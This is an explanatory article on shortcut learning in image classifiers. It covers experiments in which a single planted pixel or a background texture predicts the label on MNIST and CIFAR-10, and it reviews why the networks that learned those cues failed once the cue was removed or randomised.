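# Single-pixel label cues and excessive invariance: why classifiers learn a shortcut and fail when it is removed

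## Classifiers, shortcuts and the two ways a network can misread an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. Engineers train a neural network to do this by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on many examples, rather than by writing rules by hand. The network can learn any rule that produces the right labels, including one nobody intended. If every training photograph of a cow contains grass and no other photograph does, detecting grass works as well as detecting cows. Researchers call learning this kind of rule shortcut learning.

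In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) added one pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, whose position indicated the digit. Networks trained on these pictures misclassified most digits when the pixel was removed. The researchers attributed this to the networks no longer responding to the digit's shape, which they called excessive invariance.

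### MNIST and the cross-entropy loss

The digits came from MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of handwritten numerals from 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as a list of 784 brightness values. Each numeral is scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred in the grid, which leaves a mostly blank margin where a small mark would touch none of the pen strokes.

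Classifying MNIST digits is easy by current standards. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports that even simple models achieve over 95% accuracy, and describes MNIST as more of a sanity check than a benchmark. This makes it useful for studying shortcuts, because the difficulty of recognising the digits can't explain a failure.

For each image, a digit classifier computes ten scores called logits, one per class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the largest of the ten determines the output label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten results. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

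Suppose the picture shows a 3, and the logits are 4 for "3", 2 for "5" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and eight ones, which add up to 70.0. The probability is therefore 0.78 for "3" and 0.11 for "5", and the loss is −ln 0.78, or about 0.25. If the correct label were 5, the same logits would give a loss of 2.25, close to the 2.30 that results from assigning equal probability to all ten classes. When the correct label is 3, raising its logit from 4 to 8 increases its probability to 0.995 and reduces the loss to 0.005.

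Training repeats this calculation over many small batches of pictures and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss. *Dive into Deep Learning* shows that the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. In the example, the slope for "3" is −0.22 at the start and only −0.005 once the logit reaches 8.

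The formula contains only the logits and the label, so the loss doesn't depend on which pixels the logits came from. A probability of 0.995 gives the same loss whether it comes from the curves of a 3 or from a mark in the margin.

### Same-source and shifted tests

A network with enough weights can memorise its training pictures, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it will classify new ones correctly. Practitioners therefore hold some pictures back and measure the error on those. They assume that the pictures in both sets are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. If so, the test error estimates the error on further pictures from that distribution, and 10,000 test pictures make the estimate fairly precise. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) measured a test error of 0.82%, give or take 0.2 percentage points, for a variant of LeNet-5, a small convolutional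 network from the 1990s.

Test error estimates a network's error only on pictures from the same source as the test set. Suppose every picture in the training and test sets carries a mark whose position encodes its label, and one network classifies by the pen strokes while another classifies by the mark. If both rules are always right, the networks give the same answer on every picture the source can generate, so even a test set of ten million pictures could not distinguish them. If the mark agreed with the label only 99.2% of the time, a network that used only the mark would err on 0.8% of test pictures, matching LeNet-5's score. Splitting the data at random, which is otherwise good practice, ensures that the mark appears in both the training and test sets.

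This also happens outside toy examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars whose developers had added images from a game rendering engine to the training data. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn all the roadside with one simple texture and the detector had learned that texture.

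Telling such rules apart requires a different kind of test data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on, and one such shift led to the creation of MNIST. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had released training digits written by Census Bureau employees and test digits written by high-school students. Classifiers with error rates below 1% on the employees' digits got roughly 10% of the students' digits wrong. Yadav and Bottou recount that MNIST's creators mixed the two groups of writers because they wanted the training and test sets to have similar distributions. This made MNIST a convenient benchmark but removed the difference that had exposed the classifiers' weakness.

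Some shifts between training and test data don't make a fair test. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped but the pictures stayed the same, no classifier could detect the change or adapt to it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a shifted test differ clearly from the training data and have a well-defined intended solution. It also recommends that the test be hard for most current models, though this affects whether the test is interesting more than whether it is valid. Erasing a mark from the margin of a digit picture is about as clean as such tests get, because a person reads the same digit before and after.

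One network passing a shifted test, however, is only limited evidence about the next network trained with the same recipe. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of outcomes from health records. The models in each set differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Models with equivalent scores on same-source data performed differently on stress tests, which include shifted tests. The paper calls such a recipe underspecified because the data and the loss do not determine which of many equally accurate models it produces.

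### Cues, core features and shortcuts

A cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, such as the mark in the margin. A core feature is the one people intend the model to use, which for MNIST is the shape of the digit. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue, works on data like the training data and fails when the cue is absent or misleading. Cues and shortcuts are distinct because a dataset can contain a cue that a particular network never uses.

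This notion of a shortcut comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who arrange decision rules in nested sets. Among all possible rules, only some give the right labels on the training data. A smaller set also works on new data from the same source; the rules that drop out at this point are cases of overfitting, of which memorisation is the plainest. A smaller set still works on shifted data. The rules that fail only there are the shortcuts, and what remains is the intended solution. For digits with a mark in the margin the sorting looks like this:

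| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same source | New pictures, mark erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "3" every time | fails | fails | fails |
| Look for an identical picture in a stored copy of the training set | works | fails | fails |
| Use the position of the mark | works | works | fails |
| Use the shape of the digit | works | works | works |

One illustration of shortcut learning uses pictures of stars and moons instead of digits. During training, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network easily classified new pictures that resembled the training set, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated category. At least three rules would have worked on the new pictures that resembled the training set: classifying by shape, classifying by location, and counting white pixels, since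 the moons were smaller.

A test with randomised sizes would expose the pixel-counting rule but not a rule based on location. A shifted test rules out only the shortcuts that its shift breaks, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

They add in a footnote that a convolutional network could not, by design, take the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. This looks too strong as a general claim. The networks that failed when Jacobsen and colleagues removed their pixel were convolutional, and only the pixel's position encoded the digit.

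Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Some authors mean a feature that is accurate on data from the same source but fails when the data distribution shifts. Others mean a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, or one that small adversarial changes can break. Li and colleagues propose a comparative definition and prove that, under it, every model with an accuracy strictly between zero and one has some shortcut relative to the core feature. Because this makes shortcuts universal almost by construction, the definition is less useful for determining whether a particular network relied on a particular cue.

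*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which a feature is spurious if it adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides during training, but not in deployment. The mark in the margin fits this definition poorly because a digit's shape already determines its label in nearly every case. The mark therefore adds almost no information, yet a network may rely on it entirely.

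D'Amour and colleagues draw a distinction that explains the misfit. In some problems, the cue holds information that the core feature lacks. The most accurate model on data from the same source as the training set must then use the cue, so accuracy on that data conflicts with good behaviour on other data. In other problems, the core feature is sufficient by itself, and a model that avoids the cue can be just as accurate, but training fails to single it out. Marked digits belong to the second group, which is part of their appeal as an experiment, because the network could have learned the better solution without losing accuracy.

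### Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance

A classifier that correctly labels an MNIST picture of a handwritten 3 can still go wrong in two ways on pictures close to that one.

Slightly changing the brightness of many pixels in an image of a 3 can make a classifier output a different digit, even though a person still reads a 3. This is the familiar kind of adversarial example, and the error is one of excessive sensitivity, because the output changes although the correct label has not. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a simple model, logistic regression, to tell 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction most increased the model's error, the error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits easily.

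Logistic regression multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If each of the 784 pixels changes by 0.25, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the total. These small changes add up to 196 times the average size of a weight.

Alternatively, someone can redraw the 3 so that its correct label changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed only 20 pixels of a real MNIST 3, under 3% of the picture, and people then labelled it a 5. A classifier with excessive invariance still outputs "3". In the paper's illustration, an ordinary classifier is prone to the adversarial example near the 3, while a different classifier, trained to withstand small perturbations, misses the new 5.

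Some invariance is desirable. A 3 that moves two pixels to the left is still a 3, so a good classifier's output should not change. Invariance is excessive when the correct label changes but the output does not, and judging whether the label has changed usually takes a person. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search method that generates both adversarial and invariant images for the same network. Testing whether the invariant images were still recognisable required showing them to human viewers and to other networks.

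A shortcut involves both kinds of error. A network that uses only the mark in the margin will still output "3" if the 3 is replaced with a 5 and the mark stays where it was, which is excessive invariance. If the mark is erased and the 3 is left alone, the output may well change, which is excessive sensitivity by the definitions above. Jacobsen and colleagues treat these as complementary descriptions and point out that the same misread picture can fall under either, depending on which picture it is compared with.

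They still emphasize invariance, and there is a practical reason to agree. Making the network less sensitive to that one pixel would stop it from relying on the mark, but would not by itself make the output depend on the pen strokes. The network could then rely on any other cue in the training pictures, such as a background texture.

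## The MNIST experiment with the label hidden in one pixel

Jacobsen and colleagues tested both a mark in the margin and a background texture as cues on MNIST. They built a dataset for each cue, called the pair shiftMNIST, and trained networks on them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They presented the results at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations.

### Building the two datasets

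In binary shiftMNIST, every training picture has one extra pixel at its left border. The pixel's position along the border gives the class, so all the 0s have it in one place, all the 1s in another, and so on for ten places. The pen strokes are unchanged. The extra pixel is 0.13% of the picture, whereas the strokes of a typical digit cover roughly 150 pixels. The shifted test set is the ordinary MNIST test set, without the extra pixel.

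In textured shiftMNIST, a patch of texture fills the background behind each digit. During training, each class has its own type of texture, so all the 3s might appear on stripes and all the 5s on a honeycomb. In the test images, the texture behind each digit is random.

Both cues always match the label during training, so a network could reach zero training error by using the cue, the digit's shape or both. Jacobsen and colleagues did not vary how often the cue matched the label, so their results don't show what would happen if the pixel matched it only 90% of the time. Later single-pixel studies address that question.

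Convolutional networks can detect the pixel's position because most of them pad the image with zeros around its border before filtering it. A filter near the edge then gives a different result from the same filter in the middle, and later layers can use that difference to determine position. Many networks also end in a layer with separate weights for each region of the image, which gives them another way to distinguish positions.

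The paper's appendix describes training with random shifts of three pixels, a common way to make a network tolerate small movements of the digit. It also reports a test error of 0.39% on ordinary MNIST, so the digits themselves were not too hard to classify. Anyone replicating the pixel version should probably add the pixel after the shift, because ten positions along a 28-pixel border can be at most three pixels apart, and a vertical shift of three could move one class's pixel to the next class's position.

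### Errors on the shifted tests

Jacobsen and colleagues trained a ResNet and an invertible network. A ResNet is a widely used convolutional design in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. An invertible network's internal representation contains enough information to reconstruct the picture exactly.

| Dataset | Network | Training error | Error on shifted test | Correct on shifted test |
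|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | ResNet | 0.00% | 73.80% | 26.20% |
| Binary | Invertible | 0.00% | 57.09% | 42.91% |
| Textured | ResNet | 0.00% | 87.83% | 12.17% |
| Textured | Invertible | 0.18% | 73.71% | 26.29% |

The baseline for these errors is the error of a rule that uses only the pixel. With the pixel gone, the left border looks the same in every picture, so such a rule cannot tell the pictures apart. If it guesses at random among the ten classes, it is wrong 90% of the time. If it gives the same answer to every picture, its error depends on how common that digit is. The most common digit in the MNIST test set is one, with 1,135 pictures, and the least common is five, with 892, so the error of a constant answer is between 88.65% and 91.08%.

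The baseline error for the textured version is also 90%, for a slightly different reason. A rule that uses only the background is right when the random texture is the one paired with that digit in training. With ten equally likely textures, this happens in one picture out of ten.

All four errors are below 90%, but by very different amounts. To compare them, suppose a network identifies a fraction *f* of the digits by their shape and is right one time in ten on the rest, so its accuracy is *f* + (1 − *f*)/10. The ResNet's accuracy of 26.20% on the pixel version then gives an *f* of 18%. For the invertible network, *f* is 37% on the pixel version and 18% on the textured version, and for the textured ResNet it is about 2%. The division is artificial, because a network may respond weakly to shape in every picture rather than strongly in a few. Even so, both networks trained with the pixel retained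 some response to the shape of the digit, while the outputs of the ResNet trained with textures were close to what the texture alone would produce.

Even that ResNet's error was 2.17 percentage points below the 90% baseline. Random variation is unlikely to explain the gap, because its standard deviation in a test of 10,000 pictures is only about 0.3 points here.

People sometimes report the pixel result as more extreme than it was. The paper discusses both datasets together and gives error rates of "up to 87%", a figure that comes from the textured version. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, write that removing the pixel cut accuracy from 100% to 13%, just above random guessing. The correct accuracy for the pixel version is 26.2%, which is very poor for MNIST but more than twice what guessing would give.

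The invertible network's results are in one way more surprising, because its internal representation still contained everything about the digit's shape. Yet the network misclassified more than half of the pictures without the pixel. A network can therefore fail this way without discarding information about the shape. Here, the part that computed the logits made little use of that information.

It is harder to say whether the invertible design helped. Its error rate was 17 percentage points lower than the ResNet's on the pixel version and 14 points lower on the textured version. But the paper gives a single figure for each network, without repeated runs, and the appendix has no training details for the ResNet. Changing the random seed alone can alter a network's score on shifted data, so one reported result per architecture is weak evidence that either is better. The results are much stronger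 evidence that a network can fit its training set perfectly while largely ignoring the digit, because one clear case is enough to show that.

### Removing a cue and randomising it

The pixel version removes the cue at test time, while the textured version replaces it with a cue that is usually wrong, so the same network can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose a network uses both features of the pixel version. The extra pixel adds 8 to the logit of the class it indicates, and the shape of the digit adds 2 to the logit of the correct class. For a picture of a 3 with no extra pixel, the logit for "3" is 2 and the others are 0, so the output is correct. If the pixel is added in the place that meant "7" during training, the logit for "7" is 8 and the logit for "3" is still 2, so the output is "7". This network would make no errors if the pixel were removed, but it would misclassify about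 90% of images if the pixel's position were random.

Removing the cue tests whether the network responds to shape well enough to classify the digit when nothing contradicts it, while randomising the cue tests which feature determines the prediction when the two disagree. The error rates of 73.80% for the pixel and 87.83% for the texture therefore don't show that a texture is a stronger cue than a pixel, because the two versions differ in the test as well as the cue. The ResNet trained with the pixel might well have scored close to 90% error if the test pictures had contained misplaced pixels.

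The removal test also has a weakness. Every training picture contained the pixel, so training did not constrain what the network does without it. Suppose that in the example above, the pixel's absence added 3 to the logit for "1". The network would then output "1" for every picture, even though the shape still added 2 to the correct logit each time. Because a network can fail the removal test while responding consistently to shape, the 26.20% and 42.91% are better read as minimum estimates of how much the networks had learned about digits.

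A randomised texture partly avoids this problem, because each test picture has a familiar kind of background. But a network that has learned both features equally well still can't score well. Shen, Li and Liu (2019) make this point about textured shiftMNIST in *Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow*. The texture and the digit agree in every training picture, so the labels could refer to either, and only people's prior knowledge makes the digit the correct answer. Shen, Li and Liu say one should expect a score of at most about 50%. Strictly, the figure is nearer 55%, because the texture matches the digit in a tenth of the test pictures and a network that weighs both equally would be right on half of the others.

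This objection partly applies to the textured version, where some of the 88% error reflects ambiguity about which task the experimenters intended. It doesn't apply to the pixel version, because once the pixel was removed, nothing in the image conflicted with the digit. A network that had learned both features could then have used the digit without any loss.

### Repeating the textured experiment

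A high error on randomised textures doesn't by itself show that a network is classifying by texture. The strokes of a digit are harder to make out on a busy pattern than on a black background, and that alone could cause many errors. Jacobsen and colleagues did not test people on the same pictures, so it is unclear how much of the error on the textured version comes from pictures that are hard to read. The lack of a human comparison hardly matters for the pixel version, where the test set is ordinary MNIST.

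Shen and colleagues made a more direct measurement. They rebuilt the textured dataset, trained a small network with four convolutional layers on it, and scored each output against both the digit and the texture. They also held back a fifth of the training pictures, gave those random textures, and used them to choose which stage of training to test. One model was the version most accurate on digits, and another was the version most accurate on textures.

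Whether the version was chosen for digits or for textures made almost no difference. The one chosen for digits classified 12.44% of test pictures correctly by digit and 95.07% by texture, and the one chosen for textures scored 12.05% and 96.44%. Since the two answers coincide in about a tenth of the pictures, no network can score more than about 110% on the two measures combined, and these models reached 107.5% and 108.5%. When they got the digit wrong, they nearly always gave the correct texture. Errors unrelated to the texture would have produced a much lower total.

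The digit accuracy of 12.44% is also very close to the 12.17% that Jacobsen and colleagues found for their ResNet, despite the different architecture. Picking the most favourable moment in training did not help either, so the network apparently never classified by shape earlier in training.

Shen and colleagues conclude that their models ignored the structure of the digit, which goes slightly further than the test supports. As in the example with the logits of 8 and 2, the output could nearly always follow the texture either because shape has no effect or because its effect is smaller than that of texture. Testing the same models on digits without texture would help separate these possibilities, although plain backgrounds would differ from their training data.

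### Repeating the pixel experiment

Wolff and Wolff repeated the pixel experiment with ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network, and averaged the results of five training runs. The same kind of network reached 99.55% accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary MNIST. They tested the networks trained with the pixel on three sets of images: digits without the pixel, the pixel without a digit, and both together.

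Networks trained on the full range of MNIST digits gave the same result as in the original experiment. They did well on new pictures that contained both the digit and the pixel, but could not classify the digits accurately without the pixel. They had therefore learned a shortcut rather than memorised their training pictures.

The pictures with only a pixel are the most useful addition. They are as new to the network as the pictures with only a digit, because no training picture had an empty background. If the network still labels them correctly, the pixel must be sufficient. Wolff and Wolff concluded from the three tests that networks trained on the full range of digits had learned only the pixel. Given the original ResNet's 26.2%, it may be safer to say "mostly the pixel".

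They then varied which digits they trained on and kept the pixel the same. They used a network trained on ordinary MNIST to compute the average internal representation of each class, then selected the training digits whose representations were closest to that average. They made six selections, from the most typical 1% to the full set, and trained new networks on each with the pixel added. For the 1% selection, they duplicated the remaining images to make up for those they had left out.

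As the training digits became more alike, accuracy on digits without the pixel rose and accuracy on the pixel alone fell. When the training digits were within 5% of the average, the networks classified the ordinary MNIST test set relatively well. They had largely stopped using the pixel, even though it was as reliable as before and in the same place. A perfectly predictive pixel is evidently not enough to make a network ignore the digit; how much the digits vary, or something that changes with their variety, also matters. The experiment can't isolate variety as the cause, because selecting digits near the average leaves fewer distinct images and also removes the unusual ones.

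At the intermediate levels, the networks did well on pictures with both features but could not classify accurately from either one alone. Wolff and Wolff suggest that these networks had learned parts of the pixel and parts of the digit in a single entangled representation. If so, a network can fail when the pixel is removed even though it was using the digit in combination with the pixel. Removing the pixel would not distinguish such a network from one that used only the pixel, so a test with the digit removed is also needed.

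## Single-pixel cues in other datasets and training setups

MNIST digits have an empty margin where an extra pixel stands out, so the result might not carry over to photographs. Two research groups tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Most of their networks depended on the pixel at least as heavily as those that Jacobsen and colleagues trained on digits. In 2026, a third group used MNIST to train a network that relied mainly on the digit, even though the pixel predicted the label just as reliably.

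### One pixel among 50,176

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, enlarged each CIFAR-10 photograph from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one of its 50,176 pixels. The new pixel's average position and colour differed between classes, and individual images varied a little around those averages. They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and a 101-layer ResNet, using the cross-entropy loss. Both networks had already learned to classify ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, so they started with features suited to recognising objects.

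There were three tests. In the Same test, each photograph had the pixel that went with its class during training. In the Diff test, it had another class's pixel, so a picture of a cat might have the pixel for dogs. The NoPix test had no added pixels. A network that used only the object would score equally well on all three, while one that used only the pixel would score close to 100% on Same, 0% on Diff and 10% on NoPix, which is chance for ten classes.

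Both networks were nearly perfect on Same, at or below chance on Diff, and near chance on NoPix, where the ResNet did somewhat better than VGG-16. VGG-16's NoPix score gave little evidence that it could use the object even when no pixel contradicted it, which the Diff score alone could not have shown.

Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, also tried a pixel with the same position and colour in every image of a class. Accuracy then fell to zero on Diff and to chance on NoPix. Letting the pixel vary changed little for VGG-16, so the network didn't need an exact coordinate. The results were similar with three optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights), with several standard methods for reducing overfitting, and with networks trained from scratch on photographs of the original size.

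The same papers tested noise patterns spread over the whole picture. One pattern added random noise to every pixel, with an average brightness that depended on the class. Networks trained on these images did worse on pictures with no noise than on pictures with another class's noise. This is a clear example of the weakness of removal tests, because pictures without noise were unfamiliar to these networks, as digits without the pixel were in the shiftMNIST test.

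### Learning from photographs without the pixel

People bring past experience to a new task, and a network might do the same if some of its training photographs lacked the added pixel that signals the label. Malhotra and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First, the researchers added the pixel to three randomly chosen classes, left the other seven unaltered and trained VGG-16 on all ten. The network classified the unaltered classes with nearly 90% accuracy. On the three altered classes, its accuracy was nearly 100% with the pixel and below chance without it. The researchers concluded that the network did not carry over what it had learned from the unaltered classes to the altered ones.

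The score may also have fallen below chance because the network learned to use the absence of a pixel cue. In this training set, every photograph without the cue belonged to one of the seven unaltered classes. If dogs were among the three altered classes, a network that had learned this would assign a dog without the cue to one of those seven classes, however well it could recognise dogs. The experiment shows that the network relied on the pixel, but it is weak evidence about whether the network had also learned to recognise the objects.

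The second experiment avoids this problem. Malhotra and colleagues trained VGG-16 on unaltered CIFAR-10 until it reached nearly 90% accuracy, then continued training on the same photographs with a pixel added in every class. Accuracy on the Diff test fell from nearly 90% to 0%, and accuracy without the pixel fell close to chance.

They describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new task. This case is unusual because the new task required no new skill. The objects were still there, the labels were the same, and the network started with a rule that already worked on most of the pictures. It is therefore hard to attribute the failure to the network never having found the object features.

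### A pixel in only some of the images

In another experiment, only some of the training photographs had the pixel, whose position and colour were fixed for each class. After training on unmodified CIFAR-10, VGG-16 reached about 90% accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Accuracy fell to about 70% when 90% of the training photographs had the pixel, and was still below the unmodified baseline when only 70% had it.

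Weight decay, which penalises large weights and usually helps a network perform well on new data, lowered accuracy when the pixel was removed. Malhotra and colleagues had expected it to encourage a more general solution, and they don't explain why it had the opposite effect.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so 5,000 of them lacked the pixel cue in the 90% condition. The paper doesn't compare the network trained in this condition with one trained only on 5,000 ordinary photographs. If the second network also scored about 70%, the first would have learned almost nothing about objects from the other 45,000 photographs, but the pixel would not have interfered with learning from the ordinary ones. A higher score would mean that the pixel had interfered with that learning too.

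In this experiment, the pixel also indicated the correct class whenever it was present. If it had indicated the wrong class in a tenth of the photographs, training would have directly penalised a network for relying on it, and the result might have been different.

### Fixed filters and the comparison with people

Malhotra and colleagues reduced VGG-16's reliance on the pixel by replacing the filters in its first layer with 64 Gabor filters, which stayed fixed during training. Each Gabor filter responds to stripes or edges of a particular width and orientation, and resembles cells in the early visual cortex. Because each filter combined brightness values over a region, a single pixel had little effect on its output, but the outline of an object could still have a large effect.

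When the filters responded to stripes that repeated at intervals of at least four or five pixels, the network did about equally well on Same, Diff and NoPix. However, its accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 fell from around 95% to around 70%. Some of this loss may have come from converting the photographs to greyscale. The conversion also removed the colour of the pixel as a cue, so the filters are probably not responsible for the whole improvement. Malhotra and colleagues also acknowledge that a larger cue would pass through the filters and that the network would then use it.

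Malhotra and Bowers contrast their results with human vision, which relies mainly on shape. For evidence about people, they cite earlier psychology research, such as a 1988 study by Landau, Smith and Jones. In that study, young children and adults gave more weight to shape than to size or texture when deciding whether one object's name applied to another. Malhotra and Bowers argue that people should also classify by single pixels and noise patterns if they simply learn whichever feature best predicts a category.

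Neither pixel paper tested people on the altered photographs, and such a test would be hard to interpret. The pixel is nearly invisible, so people could ignore it because they can't see it rather than because they prefer shape. A fair comparison between people and classifiers needs a predictive cue that people can easily see.

In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues compared how people and networks respond to changes in an object's shape. When they deformed objects in controlled ways, the number of changed relations between an object's parts best predicted people's responses. Networks trained to classify large image collections did not show the same sensitivity, so even a network that uses shape may use it differently from a person.

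### Choosing the most effective pixel

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changed one pixel in each photograph, using the same position and colour for every photograph in a class. The aim was to make the photographs "unlearnable", meaning that a network trained on them without permission would fail on ordinary photographs. Earlier methods spread faint noise over the whole image.

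They chose the pixel by search. For each class, they considered all 1,024 positions in the 32-by-32 grid and the eight colours produced by setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1, which gives 8,192 candidates. For each candidate they calculated how much it would change the existing pixel in every photograph of the class, adding up the changes in the three colour channels. They then selected the candidate with the highest value of

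*score = average change ÷ variance of the change.*

A high average means that the new pixel differs greatly from the original, and a low variance means that the difference is similar in every photograph. For example, a candidate with an average change of 2.4 and a variance of 0.2 scores 12, while one with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5 scores 3, so the first is chosen. The search took about 30 seconds and did not need a neural network.

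Wu and colleagues then trained several kinds of network on the altered photographs and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. Two were compact vision transformers, which compare image patches with each other rather than relying only on small local filters.

| Network | Type | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training with the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Small convolutional | 70.27% | 22.19% |
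| CVT-7-4 | Vision transformer | 87.46% | 18.21% |
| CCT-7-3×1 | Vision transformer | 88.98% | 17.95% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Convolutional | 96.08% | 12.76% |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 94.10% | 11.45% |

Accuracy showed no clear trend with network size, ranging from 14.74% to 21.75% across six WideResNets with 0.37 million to 146 million weights. On 100 classes from ImageNet, three networks that normally scored between 64% and 76% fell to between 9.68% and 11.48%. That is still about ten times the 1% expected from guessing, so those networks still responded somewhat to the objects.

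The search made a large difference. When Wu and colleagues chose each class's position and colour at random, ResNet-18 averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. Malhotra and Bowers had also chosen the pixel at random, but their networks fell to chance. One plausible reason is that Wu and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the training photographs, which moves the pixel and makes its position less reliable. The earlier papers don't mention such changes. The studies also differed in image size and network, so this explanation is untested.

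Position mattered more than colour. ResNet-18 reached 46.22% accuracy on ordinary photographs when trained with the pixel in the chosen position and random colours. When each class had a fixed colour and the position varied, accuracy was 85.34%, not far below normal.

### Moving the pixel to another photograph

When Wu and colleagues restored the original pixels in ResNet-18's training photographs, the network correctly classified only 15.48% of them. Its low score without the pixel therefore did not come from memorising those photographs.

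They also ran a shuffling test, in which they applied the pixel change from one photograph to a different photograph and counted the output as correct if it matched the class that went with the pixel. A network trained on ordinary photographs scored 9.82%, about chance, while the network trained with the pixel scored 72.43%. A network trained with the older kind of noise scored 48.97% on shuffled noise, so the single pixel had the stronger effect.

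The 72.43% figure probably understates how much the network relied on the pixel, because the test transferred the change in colour rather than the final colour. For example, if the original pixel had a red value of 0.9 and the new one had a value of 0, the change was −0.9. Adding this to a pixel with a red value of 0.3 in another photograph gives −0.6 rather than 0. The altered pixel was therefore in the right position but often had a different colour from the one the network had learned.

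### Data augmentation and adversarial training

Wu and colleagues tried several training methods that often make networks more robust. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. Cutout hides a random square of each image, and RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts. Adversarial training alters each training image to increase the loss as much as possible within a set limit. The version in the table below let each colour value of each pixel change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

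| Training method | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained with noise | Trained with one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01% | 19.58% | 15.56% |
| Mixup | 94.75% | 38.18% | 33.13% |
| Cutout | 94.77% | 25.83% | 61.68% |
| RandAugment | 94.91% | 51.66% | 71.18% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86% | 36.26% | 79.70% |
| Adversarial training | 82.72% | 83.02% | 11.08% |

Cutout helped much more against the planted pixel than against noise spread over the image. It sometimes covers the pixel, and when it does, the network must use the rest of the photograph to reduce its loss. The noise remains visible outside the hidden square. RandAugment became less effective as more pixels were planted, with accuracy falling from 71.18% with one pixel to 46.45% with two and 33.51% with four.

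Adversarial training had the opposite pattern, removing the effect of the noise but leaving the pixel's effect intact. It makes a network insensitive to small changes everywhere in the image, and the noise was faint enough for changes of up to 8/255 to cancel it. The planted pixel usually differed from its surroundings by far more than that, so the network could keep relying on it.

Wu and colleagues also limited the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes, which helps check this explanation. Under this limit, adversarial training can concentrate the entire allowed change on one pixel. Changing a pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, for a total change of √3, or about 1.73. A limit of 2 is therefore enough to erase any planted pixel, while limits of 0.5 and 1 often are not.

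The results fit this arithmetic. With budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2, accuracy after training with the pixel was 43.26%, 50.29% and 73.70%. At the largest budget, training on ordinary photographs gave 73.45%, so the pixel no longer measurably reduced accuracy. But adversarial training at that budget itself reduced accuracy by about 20 points.

Later methods that clean the photographs before training bring accuracy closer to normal. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports accuracies of 78.83% to 88.95% for three such methods on the one-pixel dataset. The photographs evidently still contained information about the objects that the standard networks did not use.

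### What remained inside the trained network

Wu and colleagues write that their networks captured no information about the objects. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of claim in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* by replacing the last layer of a trained network and training only the new layer on 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. If the earlier layers had learned useful features of the objects, the new layer should have been able to use them.

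For a ResNet-18 trained with the pixel, the best accuracy was 47.70%. The same procedure gave 35.97% for a network with random initial weights. The trained network was nearly 12 points better, so it had probably learned something about the objects, but much less than a normally trained one, which reaches 94%. This gain may be slightly overstated, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the procedure at every stage of training and reported the best result.

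Wu and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved from their initial values when training accuracy first reached 90%. The weights had moved much less in networks trained with the pixel than in those trained on ordinary photographs. They think this supports the idea that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights, finds a solution close to where it starts, and that using the pixel requires a smaller change in the weights than recognizing the objects.

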